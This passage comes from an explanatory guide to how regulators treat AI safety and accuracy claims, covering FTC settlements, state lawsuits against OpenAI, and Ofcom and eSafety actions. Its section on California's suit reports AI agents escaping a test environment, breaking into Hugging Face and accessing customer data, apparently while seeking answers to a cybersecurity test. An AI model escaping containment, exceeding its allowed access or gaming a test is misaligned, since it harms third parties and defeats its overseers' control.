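NGL Labs ran an anonymous messaging app that was popular with teenagers, and it advertised "world class AI content moderation" that would filter out bullying. In 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney alleged that this claim was false and that bullying was common on the app. NGL agreed to pay $5 million, stop offering anonymous messaging to people under 18, and stop misrepresenting what its AI could do. The payment wasn't just for the moderation claims, because the case also covered other alleged deceptions, including fake messages meant to make users buy a subscription.

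Later that year the FTC brought a similar case against Evolv, which sells AI scanners to schools and other venues. Evolv had claimed that its scanners could find weapons while ignoring harmless objects such as laptops. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons and flagged ordinary school supplies. In one incident, a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. The school could raise the scanner's sensitivity, but that would cause more false alarms.

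The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv replied that the case was about old marketing, not the quality of its technology. That fairly describes a deception case, because the FTC only needs to show that a product falls short of the company's claims, not that it is useless. But if the scanners found most weapons rather than all of them, the schools had a reason to buy other protection as well.

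The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products themselves. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden innovation. That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair in January 2025, had opposed the case from the start, arguing that a tool isn't unlawful merely because someone could misuse it.

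The FTC has continued to pursue false claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised that its software could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. Independent tests on general text found 53%, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that the company had built the software for academic writing but sold it for much wider use. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and keep the evidence for any it made. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The FTC may be less likely than in 2023 to act against a business that never checks its filter, but a business that advertises an invented catch rate is still at risk.

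### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have brought much larger deception cases, in which a company can be held liable for its assurances about safety. Unlike families such as the Raines, the attorneys general don't need to prove that a particular flag should have saved a particular person.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and that it advertised ChatGPT as a reliable aid for everything from repairing cars to managing health care without mentioning that it can be wrong or invent information.

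OpenAI could point to the warnings that helped it in *Walters*, but parents who see an advertisement may never have read them, and small print generally isn't enough to correct a misleading headline. Some of the statements Florida quotes, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", are probably too vague to prove false, but a claim that a particular control protects teenagers is easier to test.

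Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that people can easily get round some of its guardrails and that it tested new models too little before releasing them. The Arizona Attorney General titled the state's announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Texas has brought a similar case against the company and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

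OpenAI answered the eight states by saying that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content, and that outside experts review its policies (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This may be a good answer to the charge that OpenAI did nothing, but it is weaker against the charge of deception, because the states can accept that the safeguards exist and still argue that OpenAI exaggerated how well they work. OpenAI would be easier to defend if all its advertising had been worded as carefully as "designed to reduce", which claims less than "safe".

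### California and the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models. In July, experimental AI agents had escaped from a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that five customer datasets were accessed.

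The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. If so, a good result for the public version of ChatGPT would not be evidence about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

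California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The gap is damaging if the undisclosed incidents were serious enough to change what people would have believed about OpenAI's safeguards, but less so if most were trivial or OpenAI was still investigating them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that act against instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access,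 and additional monitoring.

These changes may persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary. The argument that every laboratory has the same problem is less useful against a deception claim, since a competitor's failures don't make OpenAI's statements true. But it does help OpenAI argue that the attack doesn't show unusual carelessness.

California has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up profits from any violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. Eighty violations each would total $400,000, which is insignificant for a company of this size, but a million separate misleading communications would bring the total to $5 billion. California courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case over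 pelvic implants, based on a count of individual marketing communications.

Companies might react to such cases by saying as little as possible about safety, but the public needs to know how well safeguards work. A company can reduce its risk by publishing precise claims and the tests behind them. Our retailer shouldn't advertise that AI "keeps every chat safe". Even the true statement that 99.99% of cleared answers are harmless could mislead customers about how much the filter does. The retailer could instead say that the filter checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and doesn't check product advice.

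### Regulators who ask how the tools are tested

A regulator can also demand an explanation before anyone has proved that a filter failed. In December 2025, Ofcom published its first review of companies' responses to the UK's Online Safety Act. Many risk assessments gave little detail on how moderation systems work in practice or how the companies test them, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025), a summary by the trade group techUK. Several didn't explain how the company would monitor whether its measures worked. About two thirds didn't name the person responsible for the assessment.

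Ofcom was also sceptical of the services' risk ratings. None of the services rated itself as high risk for exposing children to content about suicide or self-harm, although 70% of children in a survey had seen some kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks. The survey figure covers many harms and services, so it doesn't prove that any one rating was wrong. Ofcom advised taking a precautionary approach when the evidence is inconclusive, and it planned to focus more in 2026 on auditing how robust companies' moderation is.

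A company with a vague assessment may still have a good filter. It may have tested the filter thoroughly and written very little down, but neither Ofcom nor a court can give much credit for tests it can't see.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can fine companies that don't answer its questions. Under the country's Basic Online Safety Expectations, services should take reasonable steps to keep users safe. In February 2023 eSafety required Twitter, now X, and several other companies to explain what they were doing about child sexual abuse material. X left some answers blank or incomplete, including those about the tools it used to detect such material. eSafety fined it A$610,500 that October. X argued that it didn't have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, the company it had absorbed, but lost in the Federal Court in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025.

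eSafety formally warned Google for giving general answers to questions about specific services. The fine and the warning were for poor reporting, so eSafety didn't need to decide whether either company's detection tools were good enough. A company with an excellent filter could receive the same penalty for refusing to describe it.

In other cases eSafety does judge the safeguards. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company behind several "nudify" services for failing to prevent people from using them to make child abuse images. The company withdrew the services from Australia two months later. Since December 2025, Australian law has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks. In its guidance on the reasonable steps platforms must take, eSafety doesn't accept relying on a user's stated age alone. Platforms don't have to verify everyone's age, but they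 should watch for workarounds, improve their checks over time and let people challenge mistakes. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

### Seven recurring demands

These cases arose under very different laws, but the regulators objected to many of the same omissions. The table lists seven demands, decisions in which each was important, and how each applies to the retailer.

| Demand | Where it comes from | What the retailer could do |
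|---|---|---|
| Test under real conditions | The Rite Aid order required tests that resemble actual use | Ask the live chatbot about its own products, in customers' words |
| Set thresholds for the risk | Starling rated its risk too low and had no method for calibrating its software | Apply stricter rules to chemicals than to returns |
| Review flags | Apple had to rewrite its instructions for checking possible matches | Read every severe flag and a sample of the others |
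| Let people report problems | The Rite Aid order required the company to investigate complaints | Put a "report this answer" link in the chat |
| Correct failures | Apple kept paying for months after it had identified SIS | Suspend advice on a product until someone has dealt with the complaint |
| Record decisions | Ofcom found little detail on testing, and Starling had no record of any | Keep dated settings, test results and the reasons for each change |
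| Claim no more than the evidence shows | Evolv and Workado had to stop making unsupported claims about accuracy | State what the filter checks and what it leaves out |

This list isn't a safe harbour. Most of the decisions are settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them, and a court in a negligence case could still decide that the retailer needed to do more, or less, than the list includes. Because the list comes from companies that got into trouble, it shows which omissions regulators criticised, but not how many companies did all seven things and had an accident anyway.

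The demands can also exceed a small shop's budget. The retailer's filter blocks 10,890 answers a month, and reading them all at 20 seconds each would take about 60 hours. Reading only the severe ones and a random sample of 500 would take much less time, and the sample would show roughly how often the filter is wrong. The monthly total takes almost no time to check, and if it suddenly fell to zero, as Starling's alerts did, the retailer should suspect that the filter had stopped working.

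The retailer can test the chatbot on its own products fairly quickly. If it sells 60 products that carry a hazard warning, asking about each of the 1,770 possible pairs once and reading the answers would take about 15 hours, at 30 seconds per pair. One safe answer doesn't prove that the next will be safe, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. If it gave dangerous advice about a pair half the time, three attempts would still miss it one time in eight. The retailer should therefore ask several times about the most dangerous combinations, starting with bleach and anything acidic.

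That test would probably have caught the advice that put the customer in hospital. A report link would have helped if an earlier customer had recognised the mistake and reported it. Reading the flags would not have helped, because the filter never flagged the answer.
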